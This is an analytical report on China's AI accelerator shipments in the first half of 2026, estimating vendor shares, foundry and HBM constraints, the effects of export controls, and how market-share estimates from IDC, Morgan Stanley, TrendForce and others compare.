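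Gross profit grew more slowly than revenue because the gross margin fell from 69% to 57%. 智械岛 attributed this partly to clusters, since the hardware that Moore Threads buys in raises both its revenue and its costs. Revenue therefore probably grew faster than accelerator shipments. If shipments rose in line with gross profit, they still roughly doubled, from 25,000–34,000 units a year earlier to 50,000–70,000 in early 2026.

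Moore Threads' operations used about 2.17 billion yuan more cash than they brought in over six months, which was more than the company's revenue for the period. Inventory rose 166% to about 3.55 billion yuan, and the company had paid suppliers another 1.34 billion yuan in advance. The goods it sold in the first half cost it about 750 million yuan, so the inventory would last more than two years at that pace. Cambricon's September inventory would last nearly two years.

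The risk is greater for Moore Threads because it has no known customer on the scale of ByteDance. 智械岛 wrote in August that, among China's GPU startups, only Enflame had substantial sales to a large internet company. The others relied more on telecom operators, state-owned companies and government-led computing centers. Enflame told regulators that customers outside the internet industry place small, scattered orders and seldom repeat them. If Moore Threads' customers do the same, its shipments could vary widely from one half-year to the next.

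### Which companies are probably in the remainder?

The Southern Metropolis Daily and the other October reports name only six of the 11 Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks. MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX are very likely among the other five, because IDC's figures for 2025 included both.

Enflame and Biren are likely too, judging by their size. A September article on Huxiu (虎嗅网) grouped Chinese chipmakers by shipments and commercial progress, and put Enflame and Biren in the same tier as Moore Threads, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX. It estimated that most companies in this tier shipped fewer than 50,000 cards in 2025. There is no similar evidence for the eleventh company.

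| Company | Main data-center product | Revenue or profit | Main customers | IDC shipments in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaX | GPUs for training and inference | Revenue of 1.32 billion yuan, Jan–June 2026 | Public, telecom and commercial computing centers | about 66,000 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | GPUs | Forecast profit of 60–140 million yuan, Jan–June 2026 | State-owned companies and government | about 50,000 |
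| Enflame | AI-specific accelerators | Revenue of about 1.03 billion yuan, 2025 (derived) | Tencent | not named in the coverage |
| Biren | GPUs | Revenue of 1.04 billion yuan, 2025 | not named in these accounts | not named in the coverage |

**MetaX** has published the most detail. Its half-year report, *2026年半年度报告* (沐曦股份, 2026), gives first-half revenue of 1.324 billion yuan, up 45%, and attributes the increase to much higher GPU shipments, but doesn't give the number of units shipped. MetaX is therefore unlikely to be one of the two vendors whose shipments did not grow in IDC's data.

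MetaX shipped 66,000 accelerators in 2025. If half of them shipped by the end of June, and shipments then rose as fast as revenue, it shipped about 48,000 in the first half of 2026. That is consistent with its absence from the newspaper's list of companies with more than 50,000. The estimate would be lower if less than half of the 2025 total shipped by June.

MetaX's main chips are the C500 and its successor, the C600. The C600 is the company's first chip made entirely with Chinese manufacturing processes. It went into mass production in May 2026, so older products probably made up most of MetaX's first-half shipments. The company's software is highly compatible with CUDA. MetaX has installed its GPUs in clusters of around 1,000 cards and is trying to win larger projects.

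MetaX's net profit of 612 million yuan came from one-off items, including 926 million yuan in pre-tax gains on financial assets. Without them, it would have lost 49 million yuan. Its operations used 1.30 billion yuan of cash, nearly as much as its revenue.

**Iluvatar CoreX** may be the first company in this group to earn a real profit from its business, according to 智械岛. Reuters reported that it was negotiating with ByteDance over an order of at least 50,000 chips, mainly for inference, which would equal all of its shipments in 2025. The order was still under negotiation at the time of the report, so it is not a reason to add 50,000 units to the company's total for the first half of 2026.

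**Enflame** depends on Tencent for most of its shipments, though sources disagree about the exact share. 智械岛 put Tencent's share of Enflame's 2025 revenue at 74.9%, or 768 million yuan, while 虎嗅网 took 83.79% from the prospectus. The same 智械岛 article also says Tencent's purchases rose from 100 million yuan in 2023 to 830 million in 2025, which would be about 81% of revenue. The figures may differ because of how they treat chips that Tencent buys through server makers. Tencent also owns about 20% of Enflame and is developing a competing chip.

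Enflame told regulators that other leading internet companies had finished testing its hardware with their models and had placed small orders.

**Biren** tripled its revenue in 2025 to 1.035 billion yuan, with a gross margin of 54%. In May 2026 its managers told a Goldman Sachs conference that Chinese cloud providers were open to testing new domestic GPUs because they lacked computing capacity. Such tests take years, so this interest probably added little to Biren's shipments in the first half.

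### How much could AMD have sold?

AMD's accelerators, like Nvidia's, are subject to American export controls. In 2025 its product for China was the MI308, a less powerful version of its standard accelerator. The MI308 required an export license. The October accounts of IDC's data do not include which products AMD was selling in China in 2026 or how many units it shipped.

Vendors other than Nvidia shipped 313,000 GPUs in the first half. Hygon and Moore Threads shipped 100,000 to 140,000 of them if IDC classes both as GPU makers. MetaX, Iluvatar CoreX and Biren together shipped at most 150,000 if each shipped fewer than 50,000. If those assumptions hold, AMD and any other GPU makers shipped at least 23,000.

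The upper limit for AMD and other GPU makers is 140,000 units. This assumes that MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX only kept up their average 2025 pace, shipping 33,000 and 25,000 units respectively, and that Biren shipped about 15,000. Biren's 2025 revenue would correspond to that many accelerators per half-year if it earned 35,000 yuan on each, the top of Moore Threads' range.

AMD averaged 80,000 units per half-year in 2025, near the middle of this range. The range also includes the 35,000 to 55,000 units implied by a 64% Chinese share. AMD's sales may therefore have fallen or risen, but it is very unlikely to have supplied half of the unnamed remainder or more.

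### Are Tencent's and ByteDance's own chips in the count?

IDC's first-half figures probably include few, if any, of Tencent's newest chip, the Zixiao 2.0. Tencent launched it in July 2026, after the period ended, mainly for its own services, and planned to move toward deploying 100,000 cards at the end of the year, according to 虎嗅网. Tencent may have delivered a few units before the launch, as T-Head did with many of its chips.

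IDC's data could include an earlier version of Tencent's Zixiao chip, since IDC counts in-house chips from Alibaba and Baidu and has no obvious reason to leave out Tencent's. But the coverage does not mention Tencent as a chip vendor, and no shipment figure for the earlier version has appeared.

If Tencent deployed all 100,000 cards in the second half of 2026, they would make up almost 4% of the shipments that IDC's forecast implies for those six months. That would make Tencent about as large a chip vendor as Kunlunxin was in the first half, and Enflame might lose orders from Tencent, its main customer.

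ByteDance's own chips are less likely to be in IDC's count. The company reportedly has more than 1,000 people working on chip design, but there are no reports that it had put its own accelerators into large-scale use by June. Its purchases from Huawei, Cambricon and others count toward those vendors' shares.

### Can these suppliers account for the remainder?

The table compares the unnamed remainder with what the likely suppliers could have shipped. The low estimates for MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX are half of their 2025 shipments, while those for Biren and Enflame are based on their 2025 revenue, assuming 35,000 yuan per accelerator. The high estimates assume 50,000 units for each company, the highest number consistent with the Southern Metropolis Daily's list. The table counts Enflame's chips as non-GPU accelerators because they are designed specifically for AI, but how IDC classifies them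 is unknown.

| | GPUs | Non-GPU accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed remainder | 173,000–213,000 | 121,000–151,000 |
| Likely Chinese suppliers | 73,000–150,000 (MetaX, Iluvatar CoreX, Biren) | 15,000–50,000 (Enflame) |
| AMD at its 2025 pace | 80,000 | none |
| Total from likely suppliers | 153,000–230,000 | 15,000–50,000 |

The GPUs are easy to explain. The three Chinese companies and AMD could have shipped all of them without any unusual growth.

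Enflame could have supplied at most about 40% of the non-GPU accelerators, and between 71,000 and 136,000 units have no likely supplier. The eleventh company that IDC tracks could have shipped up to 50,000 of those. Startups such as 曦望 and 东方算芯 are unlikely to have supplied the rest, since 虎嗅网 described them in September as not yet shipping on a large scale.

An overlooked independent chipmaker is even less likely given the revenue it would have earned. At 25,000 yuan each, even 71,000 accelerators would have brought in almost 1.8 billion yuan in six months, more than MetaX or Moore Threads earned, and a company of that size would be hard to miss. Several small suppliers could instead account for the total, or the units could be much cheaper inference cards. They could also be in-house chips, which may bring in no outside revenue.

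IDC may instead put Hygon's accelerators in the non-GPU class. The unexplained non-GPU units would then fall to between about 1,000 and 86,000, and AMD and other GPU makers would have to have shipped 93,000 to 190,000 units. This is less likely, because Hygon describes the DCU as a general-purpose GPU.

The gap may also come from an error in the published figures. If the four leading non-GPU vendors accounted for 95% of non-GPU shipments, as 虎嗅网 reported, Enflame could have supplied nearly all of the rest. The unnamed remainder would then shrink to between 225,000 and 265,000 units, which the known companies could plausibly have shipped.

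But the unit figures give the four leaders at most about 895,000 accelerators, roughly 70,000 short of a 95% share. Roughly 70,000 to 100,000 of the remaining units may therefore belong to vendors the press has already named, though IDC's full table is needed to resolve the conflict.

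## Why did buyers turn to these chips, and what limited supply?

Chinese companies needed more computing power in early 2026 than Nvidia could deliver, so they bought from domestic vendors that had chips available. American export controls, Chinese import approvals and growing inference work pushed buyers toward those vendors, while easier software probably mattered less. Limited foundry capacity, low yields and scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) held down output, so the market shares of T-Head, Cambricon and the others probably depended more on how many chips each could get made than on which Chinese chips buyers preferred.

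### American export controls

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. The bureau had previously presumed it would refuse licenses for such chips, but it now judges each application separately. It also requires buyers to screen their own customers, and an independent tester in the United States must check the chips.

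The US approved about ten Chinese buyers, but the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that shipments were still "trivial", according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, but only in the weeks before mid-August, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Reuters, 2026), which cited the Financial Times. Licensed H200s were therefore a tiny part of Nvidia's 678,000 units in the first half. Kessler's remark also covered chips equivalent to the H200, so the AMD units in the 38% probably included few MI325Xs.

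IDC's totals suggest that other vendors filled the gap Nvidia left. ByteDance, for example, had American permission to buy up to 100,000 H200s but had received about a tenth of them by August, and it was reportedly negotiating to buy from Iluvatar CoreX. Tencent was also short of H200s, and its executives said in June that it would bring in more Chinese chips in the second half of the year, the Southern Metropolis Daily reported.

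### Beijing's import approvals and industrial policy

By the summer, Beijing was restricting H200 imports more tightly than Washington. The American limit was around a million chips, with about ten buyers allowed up to 100,000 each. Chinese officials were considering a total below 200,000 and wanted each company to explain how many it needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, cited analysts who saw the imports as temporary relief for a shortage of training capacity. To support domestic chipmakers, regulators also wanted companies to keep the chips outside the mainland, and allowed shipments to Hong Kong.

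Beijing had already begun to promote domestic chips by the time Trump agreed to the H200 sales, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). In early September 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a five-year plan that calls for clusters of 10,000, 100,000 or more accelerators and more work to adapt systems to domestic chips. The plan came out too late to explain purchases in the first half, the period IDC counted.

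Internet companies accounted for about 53% of China's accelerator market by value in 2025, according to consultancy figures cited by 智械岛. Public-sector demand also helped Hygon and some of the other smaller vendors.

Kunlunxin's results suggest that official approval did not decide every sale. A catalog of "secure and reliable" AI chips left out the company in May 2026 because it had relied mainly on the Korean foundry Samsung, according to *华为43%，寒武11%*, an article on the Chinese edition of TMTPost (钛媒体). Kunlunxin still raised its share to 4%. The catalog may have appeared too late to affect first-half deliveries, and Baidu can buy chips from Kunlunxin, its own unit, whether or not they are listed.

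### Inference work

Inference demand grew far faster than the supply of chips. *Chinese GPU industry* (Tao, 2026) reports that Chinese companies' average daily use of AI models rose from 10.2 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) in the first half of 2025 to 37.0 trillion in the second. Accelerator shipments rose by only about 10% between those periods. Older chips stay in use, so usage can grow faster than shipments, but companies must have run much more inference on each chip. The credit rating agency 大公国际 put inference at more than two-thirds of China's AI computing demand in 2026.

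This shift favors smaller vendors because inference is easier to divide. A company can run a finished model on a few cards and add more as users arrive, while training a large model takes thousands of chips that work together for weeks. Inference also tolerates less advanced chips. 智械岛 wrote that chips from 12- or 14-nanometer processes can just about manage it but fall well short for training large models. (Smaller numbers mean newer processes, which fit more transistors into the same area.)

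The evidence linking demand to particular vendors is strongest for inference. Kunlunxin won most of the orders in China Mobile's tender for inference equipment. ByteDance wanted Iluvatar CoreX's chips mainly to run its Doubao chatbot and similar services.

### Leaving CUDA

Nvidia's customers have to rewrite and retune their CUDA code when they change suppliers. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip unit HiSilicon, said in the autumn that this had been a huge obstacle two years earlier, but that new compiler languages were removing it. A compiler translates a program into a chip's own instructions, so engineers who write in a language with compilers for several chips can reuse much more of their work when they switch.

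Liao has a stake in this argument, and Liao's evidence concerns Huawei. The Southern Metropolis Daily's other example is software that the AI company DeepSeek released in late September for Huawei's Ascend chips. Code tuned for Ascend does not automatically run well on a Cambricon or Kunlunxin chip. In March, Tao still saw a large software gap between Chinese vendors and Nvidia, and in April DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) listed CUDA's dominance among the constraints on Chinese vendors.

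MetaX's revenue grew more slowly than Cambricon's, even though MetaX's software is highly compatible with CUDA, which reduces the need to rewrite code, while Cambricon's chips have their own programming language. This suggests that the cost of rewriting code did not decide which Chinese vendors grew. Large internet companies can afford to rewrite their most important programs, and Alibaba and Baidu can spread that cost over tens of thousands of their own chips.

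### How does a wafer become an accelerator?

A foundry makes many copies of a processor on a round silicon wafer 300 millimeters across. After weeks or months of processing, the wafer is cut into separate pieces called dies. A wafer holds about 90 dies of 600 square millimeters, a plausible size for a large AI processor, or more than 500 dies the size of a phone chip.

Yield, the proportion of dies that work, also falls with size. If 87% of 120-square-millimeter dies work, a die five times as large will work only about half the time, because all five of its parts must work (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.5). This helps explain why a foundry can make good phone chips and still struggle with AI accelerators. A supplier told the Economic Observer, a Chinese business newspaper, that yields on small chips were already close to ideal, but that large AI chips would take longer. Vendors can switch off the faulty parts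 of some imperfect dies and sell them as slower versions.

SMIC's yield on 7-nanometer chips had only just passed 50% in 2025, according to 钛媒体 and 智械岛. The company lacks the extreme-ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses to print fine patterns, so it needs several exposures on older equipment to print each pattern. 钛媒体 estimated that this takes two to three times as long and makes each wafer 40% to 50% more expensive.

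The next step is packaging, in which a factory mounts the processor and its HBM side by side on a common base. The number of finished accelerators depends on whichever part runs out first:

**Finished accelerators = the smallest of (working dies ÷ dies per accelerator), (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator) and (packaging capacity), minus packaging losses**

For example, 1,000 wafers with 90 dies each and a 50% yield give 45,000 working dies, enough for 45,000 single-die accelerators or 22,500 that use two dies. But if each accelerator needs four stacks of HBM and the vendor has only 100,000 stacks, it can finish no more than 25,000. If they are single-die accelerators, the other 20,000 dies stay in inventory.

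Packaging seems to have become less of a problem. Bernstein, a brokerage, named it alongside foundry capacity as a probable bottleneck in 2025, but by November 2026 the Economic Observer reported that it was under less pressure than chip manufacturing or memory. JCET, a large Chinese packaging company, had raised its planned investment for 2026 from 11 billion to 18.2 billion yuan.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) may limit supply more than advanced manufacturing does. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) had already called it the bottleneck for Huawei. The research group Epoch AI expects China's memory shortage to ease only gradually through 2030. Lin Meibing, an analyst at the Chinese chip publication ICTIME, told the Economic Observer that HBM was the worse bottleneck. Foreign producers had already sold nearly all of their 2027 output of HBM3E, a recent generation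 of the memory, so Chinese vendors would have to rely more on domestic suppliers such as CXMT.

### How many AI chips can SMIC make?

Several Chinese articles put SMIC's capacity at about 2.6 million AI chips a year, against demand for 4.2 million. They attribute 43% of that capacity to Huawei and 9% to 11% to Cambricon. The earliest traceable version is an article published on 钛媒体 by a contributor called 半呆君 on 5 July 2026. It cites no analyst or research firm for these numbers, which 智械岛 and 虎嗅网 later repeated.

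The 2.6 million figure is based on twelve months of production at 70,000 wafers a month, SMIC's target for the end of 2026. It is not a forecast of output during 2026, which would be lower if SMIC was still expanding toward that target.

The percentages don't fit a single capacity target. 钛媒体 gives Huawei 15,000 wafers a month and Cambricon 3,000 to 4,000, which are 43% and 9% to 11% of about 35,000 wafers, but only 21% and 4% to 6% of 70,000. The article seems to combine shares of one capacity figure with a total from another.

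Other estimates of advanced capacity vary widely:

| Estimate | Period | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Nikkei, 7- and 5-nanometer-level chips in China | February 2026 | under 20,000 |
| Tom's Hardware, SMIC's advanced processes | end of 2025 | 45,000 |
| Tom's Hardware, SMIC's advanced processes | 2026 | 60,000 |
| 钛媒体, SMIC's N+2 process | target for end of 2026 | 70,000 |
| Nikkei, national goal | within one to two years | 100,000 |

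The Nikkei figures come from TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). Tom's Hardware may define advanced processes more broadly, which would explain part of the gap. N+2 is SMIC's name for its main 7-nanometer-class process.

The conversion from wafers to chips is even less certain. At 70,000 wafers a month, 2.6 million chips a year is about three per wafer, compared with 45 in the example above. 智械岛 said the estimate leaves out failed chips and wafers for other products, but those would have to take up nearly all the capacity to explain the gap. Tom's Hardware cited analysts who thought as few as 20,000 wafers a month could yield several million AI chips a year.

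IDC's count also suggests that the conversion of three chips per wafer is too low. If SMIC had 20,000 advanced wafers a month in early 2026, that rate would give about 370,000 AI chips in six months. Huawei and Cambricon, which both depend on SMIC, shipped at least 660,000 between them. Their stocks could have covered some of the difference, but Huawei's older supply was probably running out. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that this supply would have run out by late 2025 without new chips from SMIC.

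Huawei's 43% is also a poor measure of its AI chip production because, as 智械岛 noted, it includes processors for phones and base stations. 智械岛 still applied it to the 2.6 million AI chips to get 1.12 million for Huawei. If the 43% covers all of Huawei's wafers, Huawei's share of the AI chips is below 43% and the other vendors' share is above 57%.

Other errors make the 钛媒体 article hard to trust on details. It puts ByteDance's purchases of Cambricon chips at 25 billion yuan in 2026, the same as in 2025, but Cambricon's total revenue in 2025 was about 6.5 billion yuan. It also puts Cambricon's share of SMIC's capacity at 14% in one passage and 9% to 11% in others.

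There is better evidence for the shortage itself. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) called SMIC's capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design. Cambricon's shipments also suggest a shortage. Tom's Hardware reported that the company aimed to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026, but it shipped no more than about 100,000 in the first half.

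Lin said customers had already claimed nearly all of China's advanced capacity for the first half of 2027. SMIC ran at 97.3% of its total capacity in the third quarter, but that is weaker evidence of a shortage in advanced capacity, because advanced processes account for only about 4% to 12% of the total, depending on the estimate. SMIC cannot expand quickly because new machines take 16 to 24 months to arrive.

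### Which foundries do the vendors use?

Most vendors don't name their foundries, so much of this table depends on press reports with unnamed sources.

| Vendor | Reported source of chips | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | SMIC | Several reports agree |
| T-Head | TSMC earlier, then SMIC | 钛媒体 only |
| Kunlunxin | Mainly Samsung, now moving to SMIC | 钛媒体, citing The Information |
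| Hygon, Moore Threads, Biren | SMIC, at least in part | 钛媒体 and 智械岛 |
| MetaX | Chinese foundries for the C600 | Company report and the Economic Observer |
| Iluvatar CoreX | Existing stock for ByteDance | One unnamed source in 钛媒体 |
| Enflame | Competes for SMIC capacity | 智械岛 only |

钛媒体 estimates that T-Head gets 5% to 8% of SMIC's N+2 capacity. Based on the article's total, that would be 130,000 to 208,000 chips a year, but T-Head shipped chips at an annual rate of 266,000 in early 2026. T-Head may have been selling chips that TSMC had made earlier, though the estimate is too uncertain to show this.

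Kunlunxin's use of Samsung as a foundry could explain how it grew without a large SMIC allocation. It also makes the company's next few years harder to predict, because moving a design to another foundry means changing its layout, making trial batches and having customers test the new chips. A product manager told the Economic Observer that this usually takes months.

Until November 2026, foreign foundries could make commercial chips for Chinese designers without a separate license if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirmed that each chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Some server chip companies adjusted their designs to stay below the limit. The unnamed remainder may include smaller inference chips that foreign foundries may have made under this rule, though no report links them to it.

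The US closed the route on 19 November by requiring designers based in China to get either an advance ruling that a chip falls outside the controls or a license for each case. Enflame's shares fell 20% that day and MetaX's nearly 15%, although MetaX has moved its C600 to Chinese production and Enflame said its operations were normal. The rule came too late to affect first-half shipments, but it will lead more designers to use SMIC.

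A supply-chain source told 钛媒体 that ByteDance turned to Iluvatar CoreX because Huawei could not deliver and Cambricon had only just resumed supply. Cambricon and Moore Threads have since built up large inventories, which are most useful when production falls short.

### Do the shares reflect preference or production?

Buyers have some influence over which Chinese vendors grow. Before placing large orders, internet companies test an accelerator's hardware, then its performance on their models, and then run it in a working cluster. A vendor that fails these tests cannot win the orders even if it has wafers. China Mobile's choice of Kunlunxin in an open tender also looks like a real preference.

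But many buyers would probably have chosen Nvidia if they could, at least for training. The Economic Observer reported that Chinese internet and AI companies had planned or deployed nearly 100,000 accelerators, mainly Nvidia's B200 and similar chips, in overseas training clusters. Smuggling cases also show continuing demand for Nvidia's products. Li (2026) found in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models even as domestic vendors took most of the market.

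Chinese vendors' market shares closely match their reported access to production. Tao wrote in March that the authorities reportedly coordinate advanced capacity centrally and put Huawei first, followed by Cambricon, T-Head, Sugon, Moore Threads and MetaX. "Sugon" here probably refers to Hygon, which Sugon partly owns. IDC's ranking for the first half is almost the same, except that T-Head is ahead of Cambricon and Kunlunxin is ahead of Hygon. Kunlunxin's absence from Tao's list makes sense if Samsung made most of its chips.

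That match does not prove that wafer allocation determined the market shares, because the authorities could have given more wafers to vendors that already had more orders. The accounts also disagree about which vendors get priority. A source told 智械岛 that T-Head and Kunlunxin come after Huawei because large internet companies back them, while 钛媒体 put T-Head near the end of the line.

T-Head's flat share favors the production explanation, because Alibaba evidently wanted more accelerators than T-Head could supply. According to the only available account, ByteDance's talks with Iluvatar CoreX also began with the question of who had chips ready. When supply is this short, a vendor with an average product can outsell one with a better product if it has more wafers.

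Market shares will be better evidence of what buyers prefer once they can choose freely. Bernstein expected that demand rather than supply could limit the industry by 2027, but Alibaba's Eddie Wu told analysts in November that computing power in China would probably be scarcest in 2027 and 2028.

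## What does a count of chips leave out, and do other estimates agree?

IDC's count does not show how powerful each accelerator is or what it cost. If Nvidia shipped mostly chips designed for China, Huawei supplied far more computing power than Nvidia, and T-Head, Cambricon and Kunlunxin each had a much smaller share of computing power than of units. Other firms' estimates of the Chinese share of the market in 2026 range from 45% to nearly 90%, largely because they measure different things. These figures may include only some smuggled chips, and IDC's count excludes computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

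### From chips to computing power

A common way to compare accelerators is to convert them into "H100-equivalents", named after Nvidia's H100, a powerful chip that American rules keep out of China. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, divides each chip's peak speed on eight-bit numbers by the H100's.

ChinaTalk estimates that Huawei has delivered about 1.25 million accelerators since early 2024 and that nine other Chinese vendors have delivered about 1.2 million in all, though some of their totals stop at mid-2025. Huawei's chips provide about as much computing power as 700,000 H100s, and the others' about as much as 204,000, so Huawei supplied more than three times as much computing power with almost the same number of chips.

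The table below applies ChinaTalk's ratings to IDC's unit counts for the first half of 2026. It assumes that every Nvidia chip was an H20, a slower model made for the Chinese market, and that every Huawei chip was an Ascend 910C. IDC's breakdown by model is not public, so the result is only an illustration. The percentages are shares of the five vendors' total and use the midpoint of the range for Cambricon and Kunlunxin.

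| Vendor | Units | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents | Part of units | Part of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | 0.15 | 102,000 | 44% | 17% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 0.77 | 440,000 | 37% | 74% |
| T-Head | 133,000 | 0.15 | 20,000 | 9% | 3% |
| Cambricon | 90,000–100,000 | 0.26 | 23,000–26,000 | 6% | 4% |
| Kunlunxin | 70,000–90,000 | 0.13 | 9,000–12,000 | 5% | 2% |

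Ranking the chipmakers by computing power instead of units puts Huawei ahead of Nvidia and Cambricon ahead of T-Head. T-Head, Cambricon and Kunlunxin together account for a fifth of the units but 9% of the computing power.

Huawei's lead depends on which chips Nvidia shipped. ChinaTalk rates the newer B200 at about 2.5 H100s, so Nvidia would match Huawei if about 144,000 of its 678,000 units, or 21%, were B200s. Which chips Huawei shipped matters less. Its newer 950PR performs up to 2,000 trillion operations per second on four-bit numbers, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*. If it runs at half that speed on eight-bit numbers, as is usual, it is worth about half an H100. Huawei's total would then be equivalent to 286,000 H100s, still nearly three times Nvidia's total in the table.

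Cambricon's lead over T-Head is much less certain. Cambricon has published no specifications for its newest chip, so the chip's rating is an estimate. Caixin Global compared T-Head's Zhenwu 810E with the H20 and the A800, and ChinaTalk rates the A800 at 0.32 H100-equivalents, twice as high as the H20. If the 810E matched the A800, T-Head would have about 42,000 H100-equivalents and be well ahead of Cambricon. T-Head would also be ahead if 12,000 to 20,000 of its units were the new M890 and that chip were three times as fast as the 810E.

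Peak speed also leaves out memory, which often limits inference. ChinaTalk argues that the H20 may run trained models better than the H100 because it fetches data from memory so quickly. Memory capacity also gives different results for three of the five vendors. Nvidia's H20 and T-Head's 810E each have 96 GB and Huawei's 950PR has 128 GB, so Nvidia's units would hold 65 million GB in total, Huawei's 73 million and T-Head's 13 million. Huawei's lead over Nvidia shrinks to about 12%. T-Head has 17% as much memory as Huawei, but only 7% as much computing power if Huawei's chips are 950PRs.

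All of these figures come from specifications, and Chinese chips may not reach their advertised speeds. Software and the links between chips also affect how much useful work a cluster does.

### From chips to revenue

Cambricon's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 5.996 billion yuan, or 60,000 to 67,000 yuan ($8,900 to $9,900) for each accelerator it shipped. Moore Threads' revenue was 1.736 billion yuan, or 25,000 to 35,000 yuan ($3,700 to $5,100) per accelerator. Cambricon shipped at most twice as many accelerators as Moore Threads but had 3.5 times the revenue.

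Both companies' revenue includes other products, so these figures are not prices. Excluding revenue from graphics cards and from the hardware it buys for clusters, Moore Threads earned less than 25,000 to 35,000 yuan per accelerator.

Timing can also distort the result. A vendor may deliver a cluster in June but record the revenue in July, after the customer has tested it. If Moore Threads had shipped 60,000 accelerators but not yet recorded revenue for 10,000 of them, its recorded revenue would be about 29,000 yuan per accelerator shipped, but about 35,000 yuan per accelerator for which it had recorded revenue. This problem affects vendors that sell whole clusters more than those that sell single cards.

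Huawei's revenue per accelerator is close to Cambricon's. Tom's Hardware put Huawei's 2025 revenue from AI processors at $7.5 billion, or about $9,200 for each of the 812,000 units IDC counted. The available revenue figures for T-Head and Kunlunxin work out to only about 38,000 and 30,000 yuan per accelerator.

Much of the difference in price per chip among the smaller vendors disappears after adjusting for computing power. Cambricon, T-Head and Kunlunxin each earned roughly 230,000 to 260,000 yuan per H100-equivalent. The close match may be partly luck, because the performance ratings and T-Head's and Kunlunxin's revenues are rough. Still, it suggests that buyers pay for performance and that a low price per chip mostly reflects a weaker chip.

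Cambricon ranks above T-Head in revenue, as it does in the computing-power table. T-Head's annualized revenue of more than 10 billion yuan works out to about 5 billion yuan for half a year, 1 billion less than Cambricon's. The comparison is rough because T-Head's figure dates from early 2026 and may not reflect market prices.

### How far apart are the other estimates?

The table gives the Chinese share of the market according to several research firms and banks. The three derived figures were calculated by adding published shares or subtracting them from 100%.

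| Firm | What it measures | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | All accelerators shipped | 41% | about 64% (first half) |
| Morgan Stanley | Self-sufficiency in AI chips | 35% | 45% |
| Goldman Sachs | Chips shipped | – | above 50% |
| TrendForce, June | AI server market | 66% (derived) | 79% (derived) |
| Bernstein | AI chip market, apparently in dollars | – | about 80% (derived) |
| TrendForce, August | High-end AI chips | – | nearly 90% |

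中金在线 reported IDC's 64% without explaining it. The other 2026 figures are forecasts for the full year. Goldman Sachs's forecast comes from its notes on an industry conference, which DIGITIMES's *中國AI晶片加速自主化 2026年本土方案比重望突破50%* (2026) summarized in July.

**Morgan Stanley's** estimate is the lowest, at 45%, and it can't be a share of the units IDC counts unless the two firms disagree sharply about shipments. IDC expects a market of nearly 4.8 million units in 2026, and 45% of that is about 2.15 million. If Chinese vendors had a 64% share in the first half, they shipped about 1.29 million units. To end the year at 45%, they could ship only about 860,000 in the second half, a third fewer than in the first, even as the market grew.

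Morgan Stanley's 45% is more likely to be a share of revenue than of chips. According to Wccftech, which cited the Financial Times, the bank expected domestic suppliers to sell about $21 billion of AI chips in 2026. If that is 45% of the market, the whole market is worth about $47 billion. This is plausible because it falls between Bernstein's estimates of $37 billion for 2025 and $69 billion for 2027, which Diakov reported on the website Aigazine. The 2025 shares also fit this reading, since Chinese vendors would have 41% of units but 35% of revenue if foreign accelerators cost about 30% more on average.

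Self-sufficiency could also mean chips made in China rather than designed there. On that definition, the chips Samsung makes for Kunlunxin would count as foreign, although IDC counts them as Chinese. The Southern Metropolis Daily reported that Morgan Stanley expects the self-sufficiency rate to jump to 68% in 2027 as advanced manufacturing and domestic HBM improve.

A survey also suggests that Chinese chipmakers' share is lower by spending than by units. Executives at Chinese companies told Bloomberg that domestic products made up 30% of their accelerator budgets and would make up 46% over the next 12 months, according to TrendForce's *Chinese Firms Reportedly Raise Domestic AI Chip Budget Share*.

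**TrendForce** has sharply raised its forecast of domestic chips' share of China's high-end market in 2026. Its *China’s CSPs and OEMs likely to Actively Procure H200* (2025), published the day after Trump agreed to the H200 sales, gave domestic chips about 50% and imports nearly 30%. The remaining fifth was probably for internet companies' in-house chips. TrendForce's June forecast listed these separately, with 56% for domestic suppliers, 23% for in-house chips and 21% for foreign suppliers, Deng reported. In August, *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) called H200 deliveries highly uncertain and raised the domestic share to nearly 90%. The forecast therefore changed mainly with expectations about imports.

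The two firms also disagree about 2025, which was already over. Foreign suppliers had 34% of that year's AI server market in TrendForce's June figures, while Nvidia and AMD had 59% of the units in IDC's count. A narrower definition can't easily explain the gap. Even if TrendForce included every Chinese accelerator in IDC's count, it would have to leave out about 1.5 million of the 2.36 million foreign ones to reach 34%. TrendForce may weight servers by value or computing power, or its estimate of Nvidia's sales may be much lower.

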